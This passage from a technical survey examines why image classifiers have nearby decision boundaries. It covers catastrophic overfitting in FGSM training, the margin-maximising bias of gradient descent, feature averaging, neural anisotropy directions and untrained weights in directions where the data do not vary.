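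Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, caused this failure deliberately by adding a feature of known size to the images. For each class, they chose a coarse DCT pattern, rounded its values to +1 and −1, and added it to every image of the class:

new image = x + β v(y)

Here v(y) is the pattern for class y, and β is how much it changes each pixel value. The pattern identifies the class perfectly and is easy to learn.

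At r = 4/255 and r = 6/255, fast adversarial training succeeded on ordinary CIFAR-10. With the added patterns, it failed when β was close to r, but not when β was much smaller or much larger. At r = 8/255 it failed even on ordinary images, and at r = 2/255 it didn't fail for any β tested.

The networks were tested on images with the correct pattern, with no pattern, and with the pattern of another class to find out which features they used. The table shows the results for r = 6/255.

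| β | Features in use | Robustness at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Original image features | Similar to ordinary CIFAR-10 |
| 8/255 | Both at first, only the patterns after about epoch 8 | None |
| 20/255 | Only the patterns | Almost perfect |

At β = 8/255, a network with ordinary training used only the patterns from the start, while one trained with PGD learned to use both the patterns and the images and remained robust. The network trained with FGSM behaved like the PGD network at first, then like the ordinarily trained one after the failure.

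A two-class example in their appendix shows why a feature can be sufficient for accuracy but not for robustness. Let the pattern be u for one class and −u for the other, where u has length 1. Suppose that the original images vary along u by at most γ in either direction. A linear classifier that uses only u has the score

u·(x + βyu) = u·x + βy

The sign of this score is always correct if β is larger than γ. The distance to the boundary is the size of the score, which can be as small as β − γ. If β is larger than γ but smaller than r + γ, the classifier gets every image right, but a shift of length r can make it err. To be robust in this range, a network must also use the original image features. (Length here is Euclidean, whereas the experiments mostly limit the change to each pixel value.)

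Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues tested this explanation by removing everything along the patterns from the images, which makes γ zero. Fast adversarial training then did not fail at any of the sizes they had used before. The network used only the images when β was below r and only the patterns when β was above r.

They propose that the failure happens in stages. To be robust, the network has to combine the easy patterns with features that are harder to learn, which makes its loss curve more strongly as the input changes. FGSM assumes the loss is nearly linear, so it eventually stops finding shifts that raise the loss. Training then no longer rewards robustness, and the network goes back to the easy patterns. In their measurements, the curvature of the loss rose in both kinds of adversarial training, then levelled off with PGD but grew about 100 times as large with FGSM.

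The effect does not depend on the coarse patterns, since random ones also caused the failure. It also occurred on four other image datasets and in a larger network. Whether it explains failures on unmodified images is less certain. Removing the high frequencies from CIFAR-10 prevented the failure at r = 8/255, raising accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 47.0%, but did not prevent it at r = 16/255. The features in the images therefore matter, but high frequencies can't be the only cause.

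These experiments show that the features a network uses depend on what training requires. The network does not use a feature much smaller than the permitted shift, because that feature cannot help robustness. If a feature is much larger than the shift, it is sufficient and the network uses only that one. In between, the network adds harder features only when the attack is strong enough to make them necessary. Adversarial training gave a less favourable result on the artificial data of Shah and colleagues. It made networks combine several simple features, but they stayed invariant to all complex ones.

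The failed networks are also a counterexample to the claim that boundaries lie only along discriminative features. They relied entirely on the added patterns, yet neither FGSM nor PGD produced perturbations that pointed along those patterns. FGSM no longer changed the networks' predictions, but PGD still did, so the networks had a boundary within the permitted shift in directions that did not correspond to the feature they used. PGD doesn't search for the nearest crossing, so the shortest perturbations might have pointed in different directions.

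### Other explanations of the failure

Recent studies partly support the idea of a shortcut but disagree about where it comes from. FGSM uses an image's correct label to compute the shift, so the shift may reveal the label. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that the perturbations contain a pattern for each class and that the network learns to recognise it. They added a training penalty for perturbations that resembled their class average. On CIFAR-10 with r = 16/255, a common variant of FGSM training ended with no robustness to a ten-step PGD attack. With the penalty, accuracy under this attack was 34%. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* also attributes the failure to label information in single-step perturbations.

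On this account, the attack itself supplies the easy feature, so the failure could occur even on a dataset without one. The experiments with injected patterns show that a feature in the images can also cause it. Both may contribute on real data, and in both cases the network loses other features. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that after the failure, a network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share.

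*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) offers a rival account that does not involve features. Pan saved a network's weights, and a running average of them, every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two successive checkpoints, the network's accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11% while its accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%, but the averaged weights stayed robust.

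Pan then moved in small steps from the averaged weights to the current ones. After the failure, robustness fell by 69% to 77% along this path, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the end. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does not correct the drift.

It is misleading to call the failure a shortcut that training rewards if the loss doesn't improve. But ordinary accuracy rises, as one would expect if the network had returned to easier features, though Pan did not test which features it used. To fix the failure, Pan resets the weights to their average when robustness drops. This works for a modified training method but fails for plain FGSM training, where Pan finds that the drift has a consistent direction and eventually shifts the average too. A preference for easy features could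 produce a consistent direction, which random drift would lack.

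## What training and architecture contribute

The experiments so far mostly changed the training data and measured how the boundary moved. But many boundaries can fit the same data, at very different distances from the samples. Which one a network learns depends partly on its architecture and partly on the training algorithm. The algorithm's tendency to reach one kind of solution rather than another is called its implicit bias.

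### The largest margin in linear models

For linear classifiers, there is an exact result. Suppose the training samples x_n have labels y_n = +1 or −1, and some flat boundary through the origin separates the two classes. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) then turns the weights towards the direction of

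ŵ = the shortest w for which y_n (w·x_n) ≥ 1 for every n

This holds for any starting weights if the steps are small enough. Under the weights ŵ, the nearest training samples have a lead of exactly 1, so they are 1/‖ŵ‖ away from the boundary. Because ŵ is as short as possible, this distance is as large as possible. Gradient descent therefore maximises the smallest margin of any training sample, although the loss contains no term for distance.

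The logistic loss falls almost exponentially as a sample's lead grows. If two samples have leads of 10 and 20, the first counts about 22,000 times as heavily in the gradient. As the weights grow, only the samples nearest the boundary still influence their direction.

The smallest margin approaches its best possible value very slowly. After t steps, the loss has fallen roughly as 1/t, but the gap between the margin and that value shrinks only as 1/log t. Halving the gap can require squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

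This slowness may help explain why, on the artificial dataset with 99 noise directions, the boundary of a logistic regression was only about 15 times as far away in the noise directions as along the feature. All samples in that dataset have the same distance along the feature, so any weight on the noise would almost certainly bring at least one of the 10,000 samples closer to the boundary. The largest-margin classifier therefore puts no weight on the noise, and with unlimited training the boundary would move infinitely far away in the noise directions.

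The theorem depends on details of the model and training. If the classifier has a constant term, gradient descent also keeps that term small, and the resulting margin is no longer exactly the largest. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to linear networks of any depth, but showed that it fails for losses that decrease too slowly as the lead grows. Soudry and colleagues note that other optimisers, such as Adam, are biased towards different solutions.

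### The margin that deep networks maximise

The corresponding theorem for deep networks concerns homogeneous networks. Let θ stand for all the weights of a network and Φ(θ; x) for its score, whose sign decides the class. The network is homogeneous if, for some number L and every positive c,

Φ(cθ; x) = c^L Φ(θ; x)

A ReLU network without bias terms (constants added within the layers) has this property, with L equal to the number of layers. In a three-layer network, doubling every weight multiplies the score by 8 and leaves the boundary where it was. To remove this effect of scale, Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, divide the smallest output margin by the size of the weights:

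normalised output margin = min y_n Φ(θ; x_n) / ‖θ‖^L over all training samples

They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the loss is low enough that the network classifies every training sample correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised output margin never decreases. The weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches stationary points of this problem:

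minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_n Φ(θ; x_n) ≥ 1 for every n

Solving the problem is equivalent to maximising the normalised output margin. A stationary point satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which every solution must meet. In a linear model, any stationary point is the solution, but in a deep network, other weights may have a larger normalised output margin.

Lyu and Li could not rule out that the direction of the weights keeps changing forever. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) proves that the direction settles in networks built from linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. The theorem does not cover biases or skip connections, which pass activations around a layer. In the paper's experiment, however, the normalised output margins also settled in a DenseNet, which has both.

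Neither theorem guarantees a long distance in input space. In a linear classifier, dividing the score by ‖w‖ gives a distance because ‖w‖ is also the rate at which the score changes as the input moves. In a deep network, ‖θ‖^L only limits how fast the score can change. Lyu and Li point out that, for fully connected ReLU networks, the normalised output margin is therefore a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. Training can raise this bound without increasing the distance.

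Lyu and Li found that longer training increased the distance to the boundary for both training and test images. But this doesn't always happen. On the two-feature dataset described earlier, the network learned a boundary with a much smaller margin than another that also fit the data.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory to Adam and Muon. It again defines the margin relative to a measure of the size of the weights, so with these optimisers the normalised output margin is still not a distance to the decision boundary.

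### How averaging features shortens the distance

The two kinds of margin can diverge widely when data form clusters. Suppose there are ten clusters, five in each class. Their centres all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A sample at the first centre has a coordinate of 1 along that centre and 0 along the other nine.

One network has a separate neuron for each cluster. Another has one neuron per class, which adds up the coordinates along that class's five centres. Both classify every centre correctly, but a much smaller change to a sample can fool the second. Lowering the sample's five coordinates for its own class by 0.1 each and raising the other five by 0.1 each makes both sums 0.5, so the classes tie. This shift has length √(10 × 0.01), or about 0.32. With suitable thresholds, the network with separate neurons keeps the correct class until the sample has moved about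 0.71, which is halfway to a cluster of the other class.

*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) derives these distances for any number of clusters K. They are 1/√K for the averaging network and √2/2 for a network that responds to each cluster separately. With 100 clusters, the averaging network's boundary is only 0.1 away, although the distance between clusters doesn't depend on K.

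The parameter-norm problem favours averaging because two averaging neurons can replace ten separate ones with a smaller total norm. To produce a score of 1 at a single centre, a neuron with input weights w and output weight v needs v‖w‖ to be at least 1, so it adds at least 1 to ½‖θ‖². Ten separate neurons add at least 10. An averaging neuron has a cosine of 1/√5 with each of its five centres, so it needs v‖w‖ = √5, and two such neurons add 2√5, or about 4.5. The averaging network therefore has more than twice the normalised output margin of the network with separate neurons, although its distance to the boundary is less than half as large.

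Several theorems show that training leads to such networks. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that when the training samples are nearly at right angles to one another, every two-layer ReLU network at a stationary point has a decision boundary close to those samples. The proof requires fewer samples than input dimensions and does not cover new samples.

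Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both restrictions. Their data have k cluster centres of length √d in d dimensions, nearly at right angles to each other, with noise of standard deviation at most 1 in every direction. With noise at this maximum, k can be at most about √d. They proved that every two-layer ReLU network at a stationary point classifies new samples well, but that shifts much shorter than √d change the class it assigns, even though a two-layer network exists that withstands shifts of order √d. The result holds for any number of neurons, so a larger network does not solve the problem. The same shift works across samples and networks because it depends only on how the data are distributed.

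These results describe the boundary but not the features that individual neurons learn. Min and Vidal conjectured that gradient flow from small starting weights produces the averaging network. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this conjecture for ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps.

Averaging begins early in training. With small starting weights, all scores are near zero, so each sample influences the gradient about equally. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) describes how a neuron first changes direction while its weights remain small. It turns towards the sum of y_n x_n over the samples that activate it if its output weight is positive, and the opposite way if its output weight is negative. The labels don't distinguish between clusters of the same class, so training doesn't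 push the neuron towards any one of them in particular.

Li and colleagues assume clusters at exact right angles, noise of standard deviation 1 and a similar number of clusters in each class. They fix the output weights and train only the first layer. After enough steps, the input weights of every neuron for a given class are close to

λ × the sum of μ_j / ‖μ_j‖² over the clusters j of that class

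where μ_j is the centre of cluster j and λ is a positive number that changes during training. The network classifies almost all new samples correctly, but almost none after the worst shift of a length of order √(d/k). A robust network could withstand shifts about √k times as long.

For k clusters, the proof requires at least on the order of k^10 dimensions and k^7 samples. If we ignore constant factors, ten clusters would need ten billion dimensions. Li and colleagues say these conditions may be stricter than necessary, and they also observed averaging in an experiment with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 samples.

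Averaging also changes how the distance to the boundary relates to the features a network uses. In the example with ten clusters, lowering the first sample's coordinate along the second centre by 0.5 halves the averaging network's score, even though the sample contains nothing of the second cluster. The same change has no effect on the score of a network with separate neurons. The shortest path to the averaging network's boundary runs along a mixture of all ten features, and the boundary is about three times as far away along any single feature.

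### Finer labels and a different activation

If averaging arises because the labels do not distinguish between clusters, more detailed labels should prevent it. Li and colleagues proved that a two-layer network trained to identify the cluster learns one centre per neuron. Combining its outputs into the original two classes gives a classifier that withstands shifts of order √d. They also constructed a network that identifies every cluster correctly but is still easy to fool, so robustness depends on the implicit bias of training as well as on detailed labels.

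To test this on images, they merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. They kept the earlier layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and trained a new two-layer network on its activations. With two labels, the neurons for each group responded about equally to all five of its classes, whereas with ten labels, each neuron responded mainly to one class. This shows that the new network averaged features extracted by the earlier layers, but it does not show that networks average patterns in the pixels.

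Another experiment used complete ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, where the two classes were odd and even digits. The networks trained with ten labels were more robust to PGD attacks than those trained with two, even though all of them were tested on the same two-class task. This agrees with the theory, but ten labels also provide more information about the images, which might improve robustness in other ways.

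Min and Vidal changed the network instead of the labels. They replaced the ReLU output of each neuron with

ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

For an input of length 1, this is the usual output multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and x, raised to the power p − 1. The extra factor reduces the output of neurons that point between several clusters. With p = 3, it divides the output of a neuron that averages five clusters by 5, but doesn't change the output of a neuron that points directly at one centre.

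In the parameter norm calculation, two averaging neurons would now add about 22, while ten separate neurons would add 10, so averaging no longer gives the smaller norm. At p = 2, the two solutions would add the same amount, which may be why Min and Vidal conjecture that networks learn separate clusters only when p is at least 3. In their experiments on real datasets, shallow networks with the new activation were much more robust than those with ReLU.

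Averaging is less of a concern when all samples of a class point in similar directions. Min, Zhu and Vidal study data in which any two samples have a positive inner product if they belong to the same class and a negative one if they don't. Under some further assumptions about the data and the starting weights, each neuron that responds to a class approaches that class's own largest-margin direction. Clusters at right angles don't meet the inner-product condition because their inner products are zero.

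### Which margin adversarial training maximises

Adversarial training has a different implicit bias. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, analysed it for linear logistic regression with attacks that can change every input value by up to c. They proved that gradient descent approaches the direction w of length 1 that maximises

the smallest value of y_n (w·x_n) − c‖w‖₁ over all training samples

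where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The second term is the most that an attack can subtract from a sample's score. This robust margin is the Euclidean distance from the boundary to the nearest training sample after the worst permitted shift. The theorem assumes that a flat boundary can separate all the shifted samples. Earlier work had proved convergence only for extremely small steps, whereas Feng and Paudice allow steps of any constant size.

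One of the paper's examples has two samples of the same class, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and c = 0.25. The table gives the limits of ordinary and adversarial training, with distances measured from the first sample.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the weights | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Euclidean distance to the boundary | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Smallest change per coordinate that reaches the boundary | 0.42 | 0.50 |
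| Distance along the second axis | 1.25 | Infinite |

Adversarial training increases the change per coordinate needed to reach the boundary but slightly reduces the Euclidean distance to it. It also makes the classifier ignore the second coordinate, because an attack can reduce that coordinate from 0.25 to zero in the first sample. This fits the explanation suggested earlier for CIFAR-10, that adversarial training discourages networks from using features smaller than the permitted shift.

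The classifier may take a very long time to become invariant in this way. Feng and Paudice constructed datasets with one large coordinate and a huge number of coordinates far smaller than c. The best robust classifier ignores the small coordinates, but during training their weights keep oscillating around zero. For any number of training steps, there is such a dataset on which the adversarial loss is still above a fixed value after that many steps, whatever the step size.

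These theorems apply only to linear models. Feng and Paudice also trained several kinds of neural network on CIFAR-10, but studied only the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. Their experiments therefore don't show which margin in input space, if any, adversarial training maximises in deep networks.

### Directions that an architecture prefers

Even before training, a network's architecture makes some directions easier to learn than others. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, demonstrated this with a family of artificial datasets of 32 by 32 grey-scale images. Each image has the form

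x = εyv + noise

where v is a fixed pattern of length 1, y is the label and the noise varies in every direction except v. A single flat boundary separates the classes perfectly. The datasets differ only in the direction of v, so a method that treated all directions alike would find them equally hard.

With 10,000 training images, ε = 1 and noise of standard deviation 3, almost all of the convolutional networks fit the training data nearly perfectly, but their accuracy on new images was high for some frequencies of v and poor for others. Even a large DenseNet did well on only a few of these datasets, and a simple logistic regression outperformed it. When the noise was weaker, the networks still took much longer to learn some frequencies than others.

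Pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring values in fewer numbers, are a major reason that accuracy varies with frequency. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed these layers, accuracy became similar at all frequencies. It also improved, even though removing them increased the networks' capacity, so capacity alone can't explain the earlier failures.

Pooling loses information unevenly. If a layer averages neighbouring pairs of pixels, a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1 disappears. Other patterns survive, but because pooling keeps fewer values, several input frequencies map to the same output frequency, and their noise mixes with the feature. Pooling can also slow training for some directions even when no information is lost. In a simplified linear model, the convolutional filters can fully compensate for a pooling layer that weakens a frequency. But the weakened feature has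 little influence on the loss compared with the noise at other frequencies, so gradient descent learns it slowly.

The neural anisotropy directions (NADs) of an architecture are a set of directions at right angles to one another, ordered from those it learns most easily to those it learns with most difficulty. Training a network on a separate dataset for every possible direction would take far too long, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimate the NADs from untrained networks:

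1. Draw random starting weights and compute the gradient g of the score with respect to the input.
2. Repeat this many times and average the matrices gg^T, which gives a matrix C.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of C and sort them by eigenvalue, starting with the largest.

For a direction v, v^T C v is the average squared rate at which an untrained network's score changes along v. The first NADs are therefore the directions to which the architecture is most sensitive before training.

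When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues placed the feature of the artificial dataset along different neural anisotropy directions (NADs), accuracy fell steadily from the first NAD to the last. The order of the NADs differs between architectures and does not simply run from low to high frequencies. In a ResNet-18, for example, a single NAD combines many separate frequencies. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which do best on natural images, had the strongest directional biases.

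### What linearised networks explain

The gradients of an untrained network describe its sensitivity, but it isn't obvious why this should predict what it learns. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, studied this with a linearised network, which approximates the original near its starting weights θ₀:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + (θ − θ₀)·∇_θ f₀(x)

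Here f₀ is the untrained network, and ∇_θ f₀ lists how fast its score changes with each weight. The approximation is linear in the weights but can be a complicated function of the input. Its neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by taking the dot product of their weight gradients, ∇_θ f₀(x)·∇_θ f₀(x′). The linearised network learns a classification task more easily the better the task aligns with this kernel.

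For inputs with the same random variation in every direction, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues proved that the alignment of a linear feature along u is

‖M u‖²

where M contains the average mixed derivatives of the score, first by input value and then by weight. ‖M u‖ is large if small changes to the weights have a strong effect on how the score responds to movement along u. Such a direction is easy to learn because gradient descent can quickly make the network respond to it. The NADs of the linearised network are the singular vectors of M, the directions that rank this effect from strongest to weakest.

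The real networks also performed better along the early NADs predicted in this way than along the late ones. The linearisation therefore explains this ordering, but it does not predict the networks' accuracy. The original networks did much better than their linearised versions on these linear tasks, but much worse on tasks that used the kernel to label CIFAR-10 images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute such failures mostly to changes in the kernel during training, which the linearised network leaves out.

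### Preferred directions on real images

An architecture's directional bias also affects what it learns from real images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues added an artificial feature to the CIFAR-10 training images by replacing their content along two neighbouring NADs with small values that identify the class. They trained a ResNet-18 on these images and tested it on ordinary ones, which lack the feature. If the feature lay along the first NADs, accuracy was very low because the network had made little use of the natural features during training. If it lay along the last NADs, the network classified ordinary images almost perfectly. The feature had the same size and identified the class equally well in both cases, so the difference in accuracy was due to its direction.

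In a second experiment, they reversed the order of the NADs in all training and test images. The reversal rotates the input space without losing any information. The networks still fit the training data almost perfectly but were significantly less accurate on the reversed test images. The earlier swap of low and high frequencies, by contrast, had hardly reduced DenseNet-121's accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network can apparently stay accurate after a large change in frequencies but still depend on the useful features lying along directions its architecture is biased towards. The evidence is limited to convolutional networks and mostly to data without mislabelled samples.

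A profile of distances to the boundary therefore depends on the data and the architecture. A long distance along a direction may mean that the data contain no class information there, or that the network learned a feature along an earlier NAD first. The architecture's influence could be one reason why networks trained on the same images have different profiles, as VGG-19 and ResNet-18 did on CIFAR-10.

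One way to separate the two explanations is to train the same architecture on data in which only the direction in question identifies the class. If the network still fails to learn the feature, the architecture or the training is responsible. If it learns the feature and places a boundary nearby, the architecture permits such a boundary, and the original boundary was probably distant because the direction carried too little information about the class or because an easier feature was available.

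## Nearby boundaries in directions where the data do not vary

The boundary can also be very close in a direction where the data do not vary, which therefore carries no information about the class. The two-dimensional example at the beginning showed that this can happen even when the weights fit the training data perfectly. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that ordinary training can produce such a network. Their result is a counterexample to the idea that a short distance indicates a discriminative feature.

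### Weights that training never changes

The network has m neurons and a single score, whose sign decides the class:

N(x) = sum of u_i ReLU(w_i·x) over all neurons i

Melamed and colleagues fix the output weights u_i at 1/√m or −1/√m and train only the input weights w_i. Every input weight starts as a random number with variance 1/d, a standard choice, where d is the number of input dimensions. All training samples lie in a linear subspace P, a flat surface through the origin, so the data do not vary in the ℓ dimensions perpendicular to P.

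For each sample x, gradient descent changes w_i by a multiple of x. Since x lies in P, so does this change. The part of w_i in the empty directions therefore keeps its random starting value throughout training. This part has no effect on the score of any sample in P, but it does affect the scores of inputs outside P. In a noise direction, the samples vary, so training adjusts the weights there.

The gradient of the score at x is the sum of u_i w_i over the k neurons that are active there. Its part in the empty directions is a sum of random vectors. Melamed and colleagues proved that its length is at least

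√(kℓ / (2md))

and at most twice that value. Each limit holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For d = 784, ℓ = 752 and half of the neurons active, the length lies between about 0.49 and 0.98, and a typical value is 0.69. The number of training samples doesn't appear in the formula, so more data from the same subspace would not help.

If the score is 1 and keeps falling at a rate of 0.69, the boundary is about 1.4 away. This would be a small change for an input with 784 values of size 1, which has length 28. Melamed and colleagues argue that scores near the boundary stay small because training practically stops once the smallest lead reaches the order of log²(d), where d is the number of input values, while the length of a sample grows as √d. But this argument holds only for very large inputs. At d = 784, log²(d) is about 44, still more than the input's length of 28.

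*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) also studies two-layer ReLU networks. It proves that a larger gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input space makes networks more vulnerable to perturbations that move inputs outside the space the data occupy. The gap does not affect how well the networks classify new samples, so test accuracy does not reveal this vulnerability. The result holds whether the limit on perturbations applies to their Euclidean length or to the change in each input value.

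### One direction for every sample

A steep gradient doesn't guarantee a nearby boundary. As the input moves, some neurons switch on and others off, and the score may stop falling before it reaches zero. Melamed and colleagues therefore proved the existence of a crossing separately, using a direction other than the gradient. Let ŵ_i be the part of w_i in the empty directions. For a sample with a positive score, they move along

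z = the sum of ŵ_i over neurons with negative u_i − the sum of ŵ_i over neurons with positive u_i

and for a sample with a negative score, they move the opposite way. Because z depends only on the starting weights, the same direction works for every point in P, including new samples. Only the length of the step differs.

The proof requires that movement along z turn up every neuron with a negative output weight and turn down every neuron with a positive one. Each neuron's input changes by a term of its own, about ℓ/d, plus interference from the other neurons, about √(ℓm)/d. For the first term to dominate in all neurons at once, there must be many more empty dimensions than neurons. The theorem assumes

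ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d)

and guarantees, with high probability for large d, a crossing within a distance of

8√2 × |N(x)| × (m/k′) × √(d/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weight has the opposite sign to the score.

With d = 784 and ℓ = 752, this condition allows at most three neurons. If one of them counts towards k′, the guaranteed distance is about 35 times the score, so the theorem provides little information about networks of ordinary size. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition as a limitation of their proof technique, and a first-order calculation supports this view. When half of the neurons are active, the score initially falls at a rate of about 0.49 along z and 0.69 along the gradient, whether the network has three neurons or thousands.

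### Tests on data with known empty directions

Melamed and colleagues also trained networks that the theorems don't cover. In one experiment, they placed seven training points on a line in a two-dimensional space and trained all layers of the network. In both a two-layer and a five-layer network, the boundary passed close to the points, on either side of the line.

They then trained three-layer networks on two datasets in 784 dimensions. One consisted of random points on a sphere within a 28-dimensional subspace. The other contained MNIST images reduced to their first 32 principal components, which leaves 752 dimensions in which the data do not vary. For 200 points from each dataset, they used PGD to find the distance to the boundary when moving only within the data subspace, only perpendicular to that subspace, and in any direction.

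Dividing the first layer's starting weights by a larger number moved the boundary farther away in directions perpendicular to the data subspace. The unrestricted distance also grew, but the distance within the subspace hardly changed. The data were the same throughout, so the starting weights must have caused the difference.

Ordinary MNIST is less extreme than the reduced version. Its first 86 principal components contain 90% of the variance and the first 153 contain 95%, so the data vary slightly, rather than not at all, along many of the remaining directions. Training changes the weights along these directions, but probably slowly, because the gradients there are small.

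### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If leftover weights bring the boundary close, shrinking them should move it away. Melamed and colleagues analyse two ways of doing this. The first is to start with smaller weights. When these have standard deviation β, the gradient in the empty directions is at most

β √(2kℓ/m)

Lowering β from the standard 1/√d to 1/(d√2) keeps the gradient below 1/√d, or about 0.036 for d = 784. Canceling a score of 1 would then take a step of at least 28, the length of the sample.

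The second remedy is weight decay, which adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. In the empty directions, this term is the only part of the loss that produces a gradient. With learning rate η, every step multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ, so after T steps

ŵ_i = (1 − ηλ)^T × its starting value

Training with weight decay thus has the same effect in these directions as starting with smaller weights. Both results limit the gradient at a sample, which does not directly guarantee that the boundary is far away. In the seven-point experiment, however, either remedy made the boundary almost perpendicular to the line of data.

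### Why the low-pass networks became invariant

These findings seem to contradict the low-pass experiment of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, in which networks were trained on CIFAR-10 images without high frequencies and the decision boundary was very distant in the high-frequency directions. The filter sets three quarters of the 3,072 input dimensions to zero. If the networks had kept their initial weights in those dimensions, the boundary should have been close.

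Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute the invariance to the inductive bias of training. In the two-layer network, gradient descent alone has no such bias, but weight decay provides one, and the CIFAR-10 networks used it. Their settings allow a rough estimate of its effect:

- The weight decay λ was 5 × 10⁻⁴.
- Training for 50 epochs in batches of 128 images takes about 19,550 steps.
- The learning rate rose to 0.21 and fell again, so its average was about 0.105.
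- Momentum of 0.9 carries nine tenths of each update over into the next, which makes the total effect of every gradient ten times as large.

Without momentum, the sum of ηλ over all steps is about 1.03, and the leftover weights shrink to e^(−1.03), or 36% of their starting values. With momentum, the exponent is about 10.3, and the weights shrink to roughly 1/29,000 of their starting values. In a two-layer network, that much shrinkage would remove nearly all dependence on the directions where the data do not vary.

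For a deep convolutional network, the formula is only an illustration. A fully connected layer has separate weights for every input dimension, so its weights divide into a part that the data affect and a part that the data do not. The shared filters of a convolutional network may cover only 3 by 3 pixels. A patch that small can still vary in every direction after low-pass filtering, although only slightly in some. The data therefore influence all of a filter's weights, and the same weights determine its response to both low and high frequencies. Networks such as DenseNet also rescale their activations between layers, which can cancel the effect of smaller weights.

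The forgetting experiment suggests that weight decay is only part of the explanation. In its second stage, the network trained on low-pass images for 30 epochs with a learning rate that fell steadily from 0.05. If the other settings were the same, the formula gives a factor of about 0.23, which would move the boundary only about four times farther away. The boundary moved much farther than that, and changes to the shared filters may explain the difference.

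Training the low-pass networks without weight decay, from starting weights of several sizes, would test this directly, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report no such runs. Their artificial data provide only a weak test. When ε is zero in the two-feature dataset, the first coordinate is zero in every sample, so its direction is empty. The network, trained without weight decay, was almost invariant to that direction. But with only one empty direction out of 100 and half of the neurons active, the two-layer formula would also give a small gradient there, typically about 0.07.

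### Tilted boundaries

Before these theorems, *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) described a similar problem in linear classifiers. If the data lay on a horizontal sheet and a vertical wall separated the two classes, someone could tilt the wall until it lay almost flat against the sheet, without moving the line where wall and sheet meet. Every sample would keep its class but be much closer to the wall.

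Tilting the boundary by an angle θ from the vertical multiplies all distances to it from points on the sheet by cos θ. A tilt of 84° reduces them to about a tenth. If the data also vary slightly in the vertical direction, tilting changes the predicted class of a few samples. In an example by Tanay and Griffin, the variance is 1 along the sheet and one millionth perpendicular to it. Increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° reclassifies only 0.2% of the samples but reduces the typical distance to the boundary to about 16% of its earlier value.

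A classifier can therefore be accurate and still have a tilted boundary, but this doesn't mean training produces one. Tanay and Griffin looked for tilting in support vector machines trained to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST. They measured the angle between the weight vector and the line connecting the average images of the two classes. The angle was about 4° with strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and about 83° with weak regularisation. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. As regularisation weakened, the classifiers relied more on directions where the images vary little and began to overfit.

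The support vector machines that Tanay and Griffin studied never tilted into directions in which the images do not vary at all. A support vector machine's weight vector is a weighted sum of training samples, so it can't have a component in those directions. A network with random starting weights has such a component before training begins. Tanay and Griffin thus show how overfitting can bring the boundary close to the images in directions of low variance, whereas the theorems of Melamed and colleagues concern directions of zero variance and require no overfitting.

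The protection from regularisation depends on how the inputs are scaled. Tanay and Griffin also trained a classifier after rescaling all principal components to equal variance. Rounding errors had left a tiny variance in components that should have had none, and the rescaling magnified it. Perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ then changed the predicted class, although the test error was only 1.5%.

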